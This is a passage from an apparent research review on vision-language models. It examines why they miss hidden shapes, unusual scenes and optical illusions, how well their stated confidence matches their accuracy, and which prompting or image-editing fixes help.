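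The researchers used only shapes that a model could name when shown them plainly in black and white. Once the shapes were part of a scene, most models named them 10–30% of the time, and in nearly every case they named the scene more often than the shape. GPT-4o had the best shape scores on all three sets. These scores can overstate the models' ability, because each model was given a list of possible answers. There are only six categories of icon, for example, so guessing would score 17%.

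When 60 people checked the images, they identified at least 95% of the shapes. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the models' scores, because the people had seen instructions and worked examples. But examples helped the models little. They tended to name the scene rather than the shape, even when the prompt included the same shape in another scene.

### Why blurring reveals the shape

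Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory VQA*, hid digits, clothes, animals and strings of letters in scenes, and found that blurring the picture helped a great deal. Blurring works because the hidden shape and the scene have different scales. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If the blur has a width of σ pixels, a pattern that repeats every L pixels keeps this share of its contrast:

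e^(−2π²σ²/L²)

With σ = 10, details that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, while a pattern that repeats every 200 pixels keeps about 95%. The windows and leaves disappear, and the elephant remains. People can get a similar effect by squinting or looking at a small copy of the picture.

The table shows the percentage of animals that models identified in the plain picture, in the hidden picture, and in the hidden picture after the researchers blurred it and turned it grey. The models chose from ten animals and "No illusion", so guessing would score about 9%.

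| Model | Plain | Hidden | Hidden, then blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 34.9 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 87.2 | 25.3 | 85.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100 | 13.9 | 51.2 |
| CLIP | 100 | 42.6 | 85.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 100 | 32.6 | 93.7 |
| People | – | 93.0 | – |

Blurring also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on digits from 37% to 68% and on clothes from 17% to 49%. It helped less with hidden strings of letters. GPT-4o misread 90% of them without blurring and 76% with it, while people misread 32% without blurring.

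The models had evidently learned what the animals looked like, and the pictures contained enough information to identify them, but the finer detail interfered. CLIP's results suggest that much of the trouble starts in the encoder, because CLIP has no language model that could bias it toward describing the scene. After training on similar images, CLIP identified 94.4% of the hidden animals without blurring, so the encoder's design doesn't make the task impossible.

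On the animals, BLIP-2 scored 93.7% when the pictures were blurred and 32.6% when they were not. Rostamkhani and colleagues say that it outperformed humans, but they compare its score on the blurred pictures with the score of people who saw the unblurred ones. The human score also comes from three people and a tenth of the images.

### Recognition from overall shape

Models also have trouble with overall shape in pictures without a distracting scene. In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, a team led by Biyu He at the New York University Grossman School of Medicine compared people with more than 200 deep neural networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, He and colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture,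 such as fur, without an outline. In another set, many small copies of objects filled the frame, which preserved the objects' inner details but destroyed their usual outline.

When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. None matched the human pattern across all conditions. Rhein-Zeitung's report of the same title (2026) gives the example of cats that the software labelled a "crossword puzzle". "Crossword puzzle" is one of the thousand labels in ImageNet, a standard training set for image classifiers, so at least some of the networks probably had to choose from a fixed list. The result may therefore not carry over to VLMs.

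Some evidence suggests that VLM encoders should do better than the average network. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (*Visual Anagrams*, 2025) tested networks on pairs of pictures made from the same small patches, so the two objects could be distinguished only by how the patches were arranged. Performance varied widely, and the best networks included transformers trained to match images with language, as CLIP and many other VLM encoders are. Yet CLIP missed more than half of the hidden animals. An encoder may be able to use the arrangement of uninformative parts but not of parts that are themselves recognisable, such as houses or trees.

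The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that the AI chatbots it tested could not match a blob to another of the same shape or separate overlapping shapes. The blobs were meaningless, so they had no familiar parts to distract a model and no usual scene for it to rely on.

### Rare scenes that really happen

In ViSiP-Bench, from October 2026, the unusual reading of a picture is the true one, the opposite of the golf ball example. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) wanted scenes that break expectations but can exist, such as a square watermelon or a person cracking a walnut with a phone. (Hou and colleagues' paper on VIA-Bench is a different work with almost the same title.) In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most leading models said 114, the correct answer.

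The team had Claude Opus 4.7 list 1,200 common expectations in six areas and suggest three exceptions to each. They looked for real photographs first and used image generators when they couldn't find enough. Some of the 4,500 pictures are therefore in the style of anime, oil painting or science fiction, so the word "real" fits the events shown better than the pictures themselves.

Each picture has a question with four options. The model first answers without the picture, so the test measures each model's own prior instead of assuming that all models share one. The researchers then drop the questions it answered correctly without the picture and calculate the Prior Adherence Rate (PAR), the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer after seeing the picture.

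| Model | PAR | Accuracy | Share of errors that repeat the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.6% | 68.0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% | 89% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 51.3% | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5% | 42.9% | 90% |

The last column follows from the other two. Chance alone would give a third, as in CounterCount. Repeats accounted for 26.0 of the 30.1 points GPT-5.5 lost. This is good evidence that expectations shape the errors, but it doesn't show whether the model detected the unusual feature and overrode it or never detected it.

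In the results of Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, PAR falls with model size at every step in five of the six open families. In the sixth, it falls until the last step, where it is practically unchanged (36.80% and 36.95%). These results contradict their conclusion that larger models are no better at resisting their priors. The researchers also say that larger models do worse in several of the six areas, but their breakdown by area contains no such case.

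Some of the figures in that breakdown must be wrong, because no single mixture of the six areas could produce both GPT-5.5's overall PAR and InternVL3.5-2B's. The order of the areas is probably more reliable than the exact values. Every model relied on its prior most in science and mathematics and least, or almost least, for physical properties.

### Measuring the change in probability

PAR counts only final answers. For open models, whose probabilities are available, the team also measured Visual Information Gain (VIG). If p is the probability of the correct answer without the picture and q is its probability with the picture, then, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

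VIG = ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

A picture that raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 90% has a VIG of 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14, while one that leaves the probability unchanged has a VIG of 0. VIG can therefore be positive when a picture makes the correct answer more likely but doesn't change the model's answer.

Larger models had a very high VIG on more pictures than smaller models did, but a low VIG on no fewer. The researchers call this polarisation, meaning that a large model tends either to follow the picture decisively or to stick firmly to its prior.

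VIG partly measures how extreme a model's probabilities are, not just how much the model learned from the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's average VIG was 10.64, which means that a typical picture multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 42,000, yet the model was right only half the time. An average that high is possible only if many of the probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1.

### Softening the prior

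The team's remedy, Model-Aware Prior Softening (MAPS), uses only text. The team asks a model questions without pictures to find expectations that the model gives a probability above 90%. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes 20 sentences about real exceptions to each expectation, and the team trains the model on them. The table compares MAPS with other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. MMMU-Pro is a general test of reasoning about images.

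| Method | PAR | Accuracy | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 42.7% | 51.3% | 55.9% |
| Told to focus on the image | 40.6% | 53.0% | – |
| Told to reason step by step | 47.7% | 43.1% | – |
| More attention to the image, less weight on the text-only answer | 39.0% | 55.2% | – |
| Trained with a penalty on answers it would give to an empty image | 32.1% | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| MAPS | 35.1% | 59.0% | 56.8% |

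The penalty reduced PAR more than MAPS did, but it damaged the model's other abilities. MAPS left them almost intact and lowered PAR by 3.4 to 8.1 points in six more models. VIG rose much more, from 10.64 to 18.84 on Qwen3-VL-8B, probably in part because training made the model's probabilities more extreme.

MAPS seems to draw on the same list of expectations as the benchmark. The researchers kept the training sentences separate from the test scenes, but a model trained on sentences about odd-shaped fruit may be better prepared for a square watermelon. Testing only on expectations left out of training would show whether the model had learned to rely more on pictures in general.

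Step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy in ViSiP-Bench, although it usually helped in BLINK-Twice. The studies used different models, and ViSiP-Bench used a prompt to elicit reasoning instead of a model trained to reason. The pictures may also explain some of the difference. Considering what is plausible can help a model recognize that a golf ball only looks giant, but it can also make the model reject a square watermelon that is really there.

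### Which error is it?

Models make three kinds of error on these tests, and different kinds can lead to the same wrong answer. A model may miss a small detail, such as the thread that holds up the ball. It may report the usual scene instead of the one in the picture, as with the boy's sum. Or it may recognise every part but fail to see the whole, as with the elephant made of houses.

Changing the picture helps to identify why a model answered wrongly. If it missed a detail, enlarging that detail should help, as it did when the AllSpark team enlarged the four-striped shoe. Blurring should help with a hidden shape, but it would erase a thread or a stripe, so it won't work for every picture. If the model gives the same wrong answer without any picture, the answer probably comes from how such scenes usually look.

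A model that describes a man holding a giant golf ball may have detected the ball, the hand and the missing shadow without inferring that the ball must be close to the lens. It can't be defaulting to the more usual scene, because a giant golf ball is the stranger of the two readings. The model's answers on BLINK-Twice alone can't show whether it failed to make this inference or missed a detail. Asking about each cue first, for example whether any finger crosses the front of the ball, would distinguish the two failures.

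## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model that mistakes an ordinary golf ball for a giant one does less harm if it says it is unsure. But doubt only helps if the model is less sure when it is wrong than when it is right. Researchers test this by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy over many answers.

### Three signals of confidence

Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, for example "The lines are equal. Confidence: 95%." Researchers can also look at the probability the model gave to the words of its answer as it wrote them. If the answer has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, a simple version of this signal is their average:

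c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Or they can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

These signals can differ. A stated percentage is text, so a model can learn to write "95%" regardless of the probability it gave to the answer. Agreement depends on the probabilities but doesn't guarantee accuracy. In VI-Probe, GPT-5 gave many pairs of answers that were consistent but wrong.

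### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model sees ten Müller-Lyer figures, five genuine ones with lines of equal length and five fakes with lines of different lengths. It answers "equal" every time and states 95% confidence, but it is right only 50% of the time.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and calculate

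ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

All ten answers here fall into one group with an accuracy of 50% and a confidence of 95%. The gap is 45 percentage points, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.45.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the same ten answers it is

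(5 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.4525

If the model's stated confidence had been 50% each time, its ECE would have been 0 and its Brier score 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

If a model gets five of ten answers right and states 50% confidence in each, its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but the user can't use it to tell which five answers are wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

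| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.45 | 0.4525 | 0.5 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% when right, 40% when wrong | 0.25 | 0.085 | 1 |

The last pattern is the most useful, although its ECE is worse than that of a model that always states 50%. ECE also depends on which pictures are tested. On the five genuine figures alone, the model that always states 95% would have an ECE of only 0.05, so a test without fakes would make it look almost perfectly calibrated.

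### Two kinds of uncertainty

If a photograph is too dark to show whether an animal is a duck or a rabbit, there is still one right answer, and a model that can't tell which it is should lower its confidence. The duck-rabbit figure has two valid readings even when the image is perfectly sharp, so a model should be highly confident that both are available.

An answer of "duck, 60%" is ambiguous. It could mean that a blurry animal is probably a duck, or that a clear drawing supports both readings and the duck is slightly stronger. It could also be a guess about how many people would see the duck first. Calibration measures don't resolve this, because they depend on which answers count as right. For the clear drawing, "duck" is always right and should get 100% confidence if either animal counts, but it is always wrong if only "both" counts.

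*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares similar cases using text questions and five language models. The researchers wrote 539 questions, each in three versions. The first has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail needed to answer. The researchers measured how well each signal identified wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

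| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Agreement across answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |

Every confidence signal got worse both when a question had several equally good answers and when it lacked a detail, but for opposite reasons. When N answers are equally good, a model that has learned them all gives each a probability of about 1/N, so it looks unsure. When a question lacked a detail, the models nearly always chose one interpretation and kept to it, so they looked overconfident. A duck-rabbit image could cause either problem. A model that recognised both readings and picked one at random would look as if it were guessing, while one that always named the same animal, as the LLaVA models nearly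 always did, would look certain.

Most of the images that Ta and colleagues call ambiguous are hard to see. One shows a bag that looks like a pouch, and they accept only "bag" as the answer. Their method can't distinguish this kind of uncertainty from the kind the duck-rabbit produces, because small changes to either image could make a model's answers vary.

Confidence would be clearer if models gave a separate number for each reading. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) has models give a confidence from 0 to 100 for every option in a multiple-choice question, but the number is for how likely the option is to be correct, and the model must choose one. For an ambiguous figure, the model would have to rate its confidence that the drawing supports each reading, so that it could give both animals 95%.

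### Overconfidence on ordinary pictures

Most VLMs state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions about images and videos. It measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, the ECE was 0.496 for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.321 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.047 for OpenAI's o3. High accuracy doesn't explain o3's lower error, because OpenAI's o1 was nearly as accurate (70.4% against 73.7%) and had an ECE of 0.245.

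Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's better calibration to its ability to work with the image while it reasons. The evidence for this is weak. The only other model in the study with that ability was o4-mini, also from OpenAI, and it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.388 on a test of mathematics with pictures. Something else in o3's training may explain the difference.

Calibration varies just as widely among newer models. On chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.411 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.725 for the older Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and nearly three quarters of those contained a false statement about the image.

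A model's confidence can also rise as a picture gets worse. In an example from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), Claude correctly said with 90% confidence that a photograph of a bridge was taken in Kyoto. When the researchers blurred the photograph more, Claude gave the same answer with 70% confidence. When they blurred it further, Claude changed its answer to Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence rose to 75%.

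### When word probabilities catch errors that stated confidence misses

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same answers. Two small open models identified the dish in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Each model answered for every photograph clean and with six kinds of damage at three strengths each, giving 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across both models.

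Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was 87% to 90% in every condition, including the darkest photographs, where it got only 22% of the dishes right. The table shows how well the model's two signals separated right answers from wrong ones in six of the conditions.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Wrong answers (approx.) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
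| Strong glare | 87% | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrunk and enlarged again | 92% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The gap on clean photographs is based on a single wrong answer, though Ferdous treats it as statistically robust. The results for blur, shrinking and medium low light are better evidence, because each has seven or eight errors and the 95% confidence intervals for the two signals don't overlap. In severe low light, the token probabilities were no better than the stated numbers. Accuracy was 77 points lower than on clean photographs, while the average token probability was only about 6 points lower.

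The comparison effectively covers only Qwen2-VL-2B, because the other model, SmolVLM, hardly ever stated a confidence that Ferdous could use. In a trial of five questions, the best prompt produced a number for only one. SmolVLM's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers, but less well. Ferdous also acknowledges that the prompt may partly explain why Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence was nearly always 90%. The prompt contained worked examples, so the model may have copied a number from them.

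Adjusting the model's confidence scores afterwards didn't solve the problem. Ferdous fitted one correction on clean photographs and applied it to the rest. It cut the expected calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. The model is nearly always right on clean photographs, so a correction fitted to them can only raise its confidence, which was already far too high in low light.

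Outside researchers can't repeat this comparison on every leading model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, for example, don't expose their token probabilities, so *Why Don't You Know?* could test both models only with methods that don't need those probabilities.

### Separate confidence in seeing and in reasoning

A single percentage doesn't show whether a model doubts what it saw or what it concluded. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to rate the two separately. The model describes the picture, reasons from its description, and gives each part a score out of ten. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores v (seeing) and r (reasoning) combine into

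confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score. For v = 0.9 and r = 0.3, it is 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.6.

The training rewards right answers and, as in the Brier score, penalises the squared gap between the combined confidence and the result. The seeing score needs its own target, but nobody had marked which descriptions were correct. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimated how certain the model was of its description:

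S = log D − log H

D measures how much the model's word probabilities change when a program hides 80% of the image. H measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. S is high when the description depends on the picture and the model concentrates its probability on a few words.

As a check, Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions, and S separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. S is therefore useful but far from perfect, and it may be particularly weak on illusions. If the fins made a model encode one Müller-Lyer line as longer, its description would depend on the picture and it might not waver. S would then be high, and the training would reward high confidence in the mistake.

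Over 13 benchmarks, mostly tests of mathematics and reasoning with pictures, the average expected calibration error fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.401 to 0.071 for the 8B version. (The paper's text gives the 8B model's starting point as 0.204, but the results for the separate benchmarks average 0.401.) Some of the improvement came from more accurate answers rather than changes in stated confidence. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, which for an overconfident model would by itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 21 points.

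Splitting the confidence score in two barely reduced calibration error by itself. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.167 for a rival method that trains a single score and 0.164 for the split version without a training target for the visual score. Adding that target lowered ECE to 0.121, and penalising uncertain visual details more heavily lowered it to 0.098.

The clearest result comes from Xiao and colleagues, who removed the images from a set of mathematics problems that need them. The untrained 4B model still stated an average confidence of 70% without the images, compared with 93% with them. After training, it stated 22% without the images and 83% with them.

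### Confidence that ignores the reasoning before it

A model can be well calibrated on average without checking its work. If it learns that it gets about 60% of geometry problems right, it can state 60% confidence on all of them. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it has just written. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B with the version Xiao and colleagues had trained.

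In one experiment, researchers replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version, left the rest unchanged, and had the model state its confidence again. The table gives the share of cases in which the range of likely scores hardly changed.

| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
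| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The last row shows the most serious problem. Confidence in an answer should depend on the answer, but replacing the answer usually changed the confidence little, and training made this worse. The result for the descriptions is harder to interpret in the untrained model, which gives one score for the whole answer. That score could reasonably stay the same when the description changes, because the model still has the picture and a changed description doesn't make a correct answer wrong. This explanation doesn't apply to the trained model, because one of its scores is specifically for the description.

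The team also blocked the model's access to a growing share of its reasoning. The model's confidence fell slightly until they had blocked three quarters of the reasoning, then rose again when they blocked all of it. Across ten benchmarks, the untrained 8B model was 7.9 points more confident with its reasoning than without it. The trained version was 1.8 points less confident with its reasoning, even though its expected calibration error was much lower than the untrained model's (0.081 against 0.402).

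Yang and colleagues also measured how a model's confidence changed when it wrote "wait" or "let me recheck". The change was no more than two points in 78.5% of cases before training and 49.0% after, and confidence did not generally fall. This is weaker evidence than the swapped answers, because a model that corrects a mistake may have good reason to become more confident.

Despite these results, the trained model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones better than before, as Xiao and colleagues found, with an average AUROC of 0.764 against 0.537 for the 4B version. But its confidence may track how hard a problem is rather than whether its own answer is wrong. On a mixture of genuine and fake Müller-Lyer figures, such a model could learn to give 50% confidence every time and reach an ECE of 0 without comparing any lines.

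### Admitting that a label is unreadable

Models can also express doubt in words. In August 2026, Oamen, Osei and colleagues tested this in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* using SciFigBench, a set of 250 charts from scientific papers. They blurred one piece of text at a time and had people check each choice of text. In 228 cases, nothing else in the chart revealed the blurred text, so a truthful model should admit that it can't read the text. In 215 others, the model could work it out, for example from the spacing of the numbers on an axis.

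The researchers asked the models directly about the blurred text, without mentioning the blur, and separately asked them to describe the whole chart. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The table shows three of the eight models.

| Model | Description quality, clear charts (0–100) | Admits it can't read the text, when asked | Admits it in a description | Correct when the text can be worked out |
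|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 23% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15% | 13% | 29% |

(The last column counts only replies to the direct question that gave a specific answer.)

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described clear charts about equally well, so better vision can't easily explain why one was nine times as likely to admit that text was obscured. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of the cases where the text was unrecoverable. Its admission and answer rates add up to more than 100% because a reply such as "The label is obscured but appears to be X" counts as both. Across the eight models, only 5% to 14% of the specific answers about unrecoverable text were right.

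Oamen and colleagues suggest that direct questions push models towards a definite answer. GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation, since its free descriptions mentioned the problem more often than its answers to direct questions did, but Gemini's results showed the opposite pattern. Letting models answer "unknown" may not be enough either. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added that option to yes-or-no questions about which objects were in a picture, and the models generally still chose "yes" or "no" when the visual evidence was very weak or missing.

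SciFigBench doesn't measure calibration, because it records whether a model reports a problem but not how confident the model is. It is also an easier test than an illusion in one respect, because the blur on a label is visible, while nothing in a Müller-Lyer figure looks unreadable. A model that learned to report blurred labels might still express certainty about the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines.

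### Confidence on illusions

No published study seems to have asked VLMs for their confidence on classical illusions and compared it with their accuracy. Most illusion benchmarks, including those by Ullman and by Hou and colleagues, record only the answer. When researchers write that a model "confidently" misperceives an illusion, they usually mean that it worded its answer firmly. Often the prompt allows only a single word or digit, so the model can't express confidence through its wording either.

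The closest work uses *HallusionBench* (2023), a set of questions that includes illusions and scores models on whether their answers are correct and consistent. *HalluPrism* (2026) adds measures of uncertainty for the 951 *HallusionBench* questions that have images, including tests of how models respond when the image is degraded or replaced by a blank one. But it groups the questions by whether they are about attributes or objects, so it gives no separate result for illusions.

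Some existing data could supply the other two signals. Watanabe's repeated runs would show agreement between answers, and Takatsuki and colleagues recorded word probabilities. Neither signal can replace stated confidence, the only one of the three that an ordinary user sees in a single reply.

Researchers could easily test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy by showing it Müller-Lyer figures whose lines differ in length by 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, then asking which line is longer and how confident it is, as a percentage. A model that compares the lengths should report higher confidence as the difference grows, whereas one that recalls the textbook fact that the lines are equal would answer "equal" with the same high confidence throughout. Control figures without fins would show how much of any overconfidence comes from the famous figure.

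## Ways to correct the errors

Any user can try to correct a model's errors by changing the prompt. Editing the picture takes more work, measuring it requires a model that can run code, and retraining requires access to the model's weights. Each of the four approaches has raised scores on some set of pictures, but a higher score can mislead if the test contains mostly one kind of picture.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

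Sun and colleagues tested a long instruction on VI-Probe's 11 size illusions, telling models to set aside world knowledge, check both "equal" and "not equal" against the picture, and answer only from what they could perceive. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 63.97 percentage points on altered images, where the two things being compared differ, but fell by 84.30 points on the originals, where they are equal. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the 15 models, with a simple average of the two scores.

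| Model | Originals, before | Originals, after | Altered, before | Altered, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35 | 14.05 | 1.98 | 65.95 | 50.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.90 | 53.72 | 30.41 | 51.57 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.33 | 38.84 | 41.07 | 63.97 | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.69 | 58.68 | 22.98 | 51.24 | 50.3 | 55.0 |
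| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.21 | 65.29 | 2.23 | 22.89 | 48.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.57 | 38.02 | 17.36 | 30.66 | 14.5 | 34.3 |

GPT-5 did worse with the instruction when Sun and colleagues gave original and altered images equal weight. VI-Probe has ten altered images for every original, so if they had pooled all the images, GPT-5's score would have risen from 11% to 61% and the instruction would have seemed to correct the errors.

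A fix needs both scores because a change of habit can raise either one. Suppose a model ignores the picture and answers "different" with probability p. It is right on a share p of the altered images and 1 − p of the originals, so its average is

(p + 1 − p) / 2 = 50%

whatever p is. A prompt that changes only p raises one score by exactly as much as it lowers the other. The results for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 are close to this pattern. None of the 15 models averaged more than 55.0% with the instruction. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on both kinds of image, but it still did worse than a model that always answers "same".

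Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 switches between recalling the answer and analysing the picture, and that its score of 65.95% shows it could see the differences all along. But a model that analysed the pictures accurately would also get the original pictures right. GPT-5 had not simply started answering "different" to everything, because it still judged every equal pair correctly when the inducers were absent. The inducers must have affected its answers, perhaps by distorting the comparison as they do for people.

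Another possible explanation is that the wording of the instruction changed the question from what a feature actually is to how it appears. A person told to judge "exclusively on direct visual perception" might reasonably report that the Müller-Lyer lines look different. Repeating the experiment with "Measure as carefully as you can" in place of "perceive" would help to separate these explanations.

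The instruction helped more with plain comparisons without inducers, where 12 of the 15 models got better at recognising real differences. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 15.62% to 55.70% and still made no mistakes on equal pairs.

Longer reasoning does not reliably correct the errors either. On part of their benchmark of altered animals, logos and other familiar things, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer, then fell with still longer reasoning. They attribute the fall to overthinking. But models may also reason longer about harder pictures, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

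### Drawing guides on the picture

Sun and colleagues also drew alignment marks or measuring grids over the size illusions. Across all 15 models, these guides raised accuracy on the originals by an average of 6.1 points and lowered it on the altered images by an average of 5.4 points. Accuracy rose for 13 models on the originals and fell for 13 on the altered images (the paper's text gives 12 for the altered images, but its table lists 13). With the guides, GPT-5 was right about every original but only 0.17% of the altered images.

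The gains and losses again nearly cancel, as they would if the guide lines made models more likely to answer "same". Sun and colleagues think the lines strengthen models' memory of the standard figure. This is plausible because explanations of illusions often use guide lines to prove that two things are equal. A model may have learned to associate the lines with the answer "same" without learning how to use them.

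### Editing the picture for each illusion

Task I of the DataCV Challenge covered classic illusions. Teams had to use a fixed model to answer yes-or-no questions about a hidden test set. They could change the prompt and the picture, and could give the model at most a few examples. According to Wang and Wang, the rules also banned systems that measure the picture and calculate the answer. The overall score was the average of the accuracy on original images and the accuracy on altered ones.

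The system by Zha and colleagues, which scored 90.48% with Claude Opus 4.6, works in four steps:

1. It sorts each question into one of seven types by keyword. "Length" indicates a Müller-Lyer or similar figure, for example, and "parallel" indicates a café wall.
2. It edits the picture to suit the type. For some colour illusions, it cuts a narrow strip from each side of the picture and puts the strips next to each other on grey. For curved-line illusions, it may keep only the red lines and add a blue reference grid. For the Poggendorff figure, in which a bar hides the middle of a slanted line, it extends the visible part of the line across the bar.
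3. It adds a prompt written for that type, which names the illusion and explains what to look for in the edited picture.
4. It asks the model five times and takes the majority answer.

Some of these edits do more than remove the inducers. Removal alone is often not enough, since GPT-5 recognised only about half of the real differences in VI-Probe's altered images without inducers. To compare the sizes of two circles, Zha and colleagues isolate them, flip the left half of the picture and lay it half-transparent over the right. Equal circles should match, while unequal ones leave a visible ring. The model then only has to detect a ring, which is easier than comparing two separate circles. The circles must line up after the flip, because two equal circles that are slightly out of place would also leave an edge.

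In Zha and colleagues' system, the prompts and voting contributed about as much as image editing, which they describe as the core. On the full test set, a version with simple edits and a simple prompt scored 56.67%. Better edits raised this to 73.10%, and adding special prompts and five votes raised it to 90.48%. For the Müller-Lyer figure, editing brought no significant gain, so the final system relies on a prompt to answer "NOT EQUAL" only if the difference is "truly dramatic". This instruction may suit the test images, but it would work badly for a figure whose lines differ by 5%.

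### How much the system has to know in advance

The system depends heavily on identifying the type of illusion. Sorting by keyword worked without error on the contest's standard questions, but a user might ask something with no useful keyword, such as "What do you notice here?" For questions it can't sort, the system applies a general set of edits, including a grid and higher contrast. Its edits for specific illusions also rely on details of the drawings, such as orange circles and red lines.

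Zha and colleagues compared their full system with general image enhancement on a sample of test images. The full system scored 98.41% and general enhancement 74.51%, but they probably answered different sets of questions, so the gap of about 24 points may not reflect only the benefit of fitting the method to the illusion. The researchers report that every method answered the same 63 questions. The full system's score equals 62 out of 63, but 74.51% is not a possible score out of 63. It equals 38 out of 51, and the other five baseline scores also fit 51 images.

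The team also labelled this sample of test images by hand and used it to compare successive versions of the system, so the final test set was not entirely new to them. Each of the three improvements to the image edits added only two correct answers on the sample. A new set of figures, with different colours and questions, would better show how well the system works elsewhere.

The mix of genuine and altered figures also matters. The system was right on 98.57% of the genuine figures and 82.38% of the altered ones. If it were used at these rates on 1,000 figures from the web, 990 of them genuine, it would correctly identify about 8 of the 10 altered figures but also report a difference in about 14 genuine ones. Nearly two thirds of its reports of a difference would be wrong. A model that always answered "same" would get more right overall, 990 against about 984, but would miss every altered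 figure.

In the official results for Task I, Wang and Wang won gold, and *Beyond Shortcuts*, rather than the system by Zha and colleagues, won silver. The silver-medal system used only a prompt with three instructions for the model: don't estimate lengths, angles or counts; separate the objects in question from their background; and consider the opposite answer before deciding. It scored 70.48% on original images and 67.62% on altered ones, a better balance than most entries achieved. The paper doesn't test the instructions separately, so it isn't clear which helped.

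### Measuring with code

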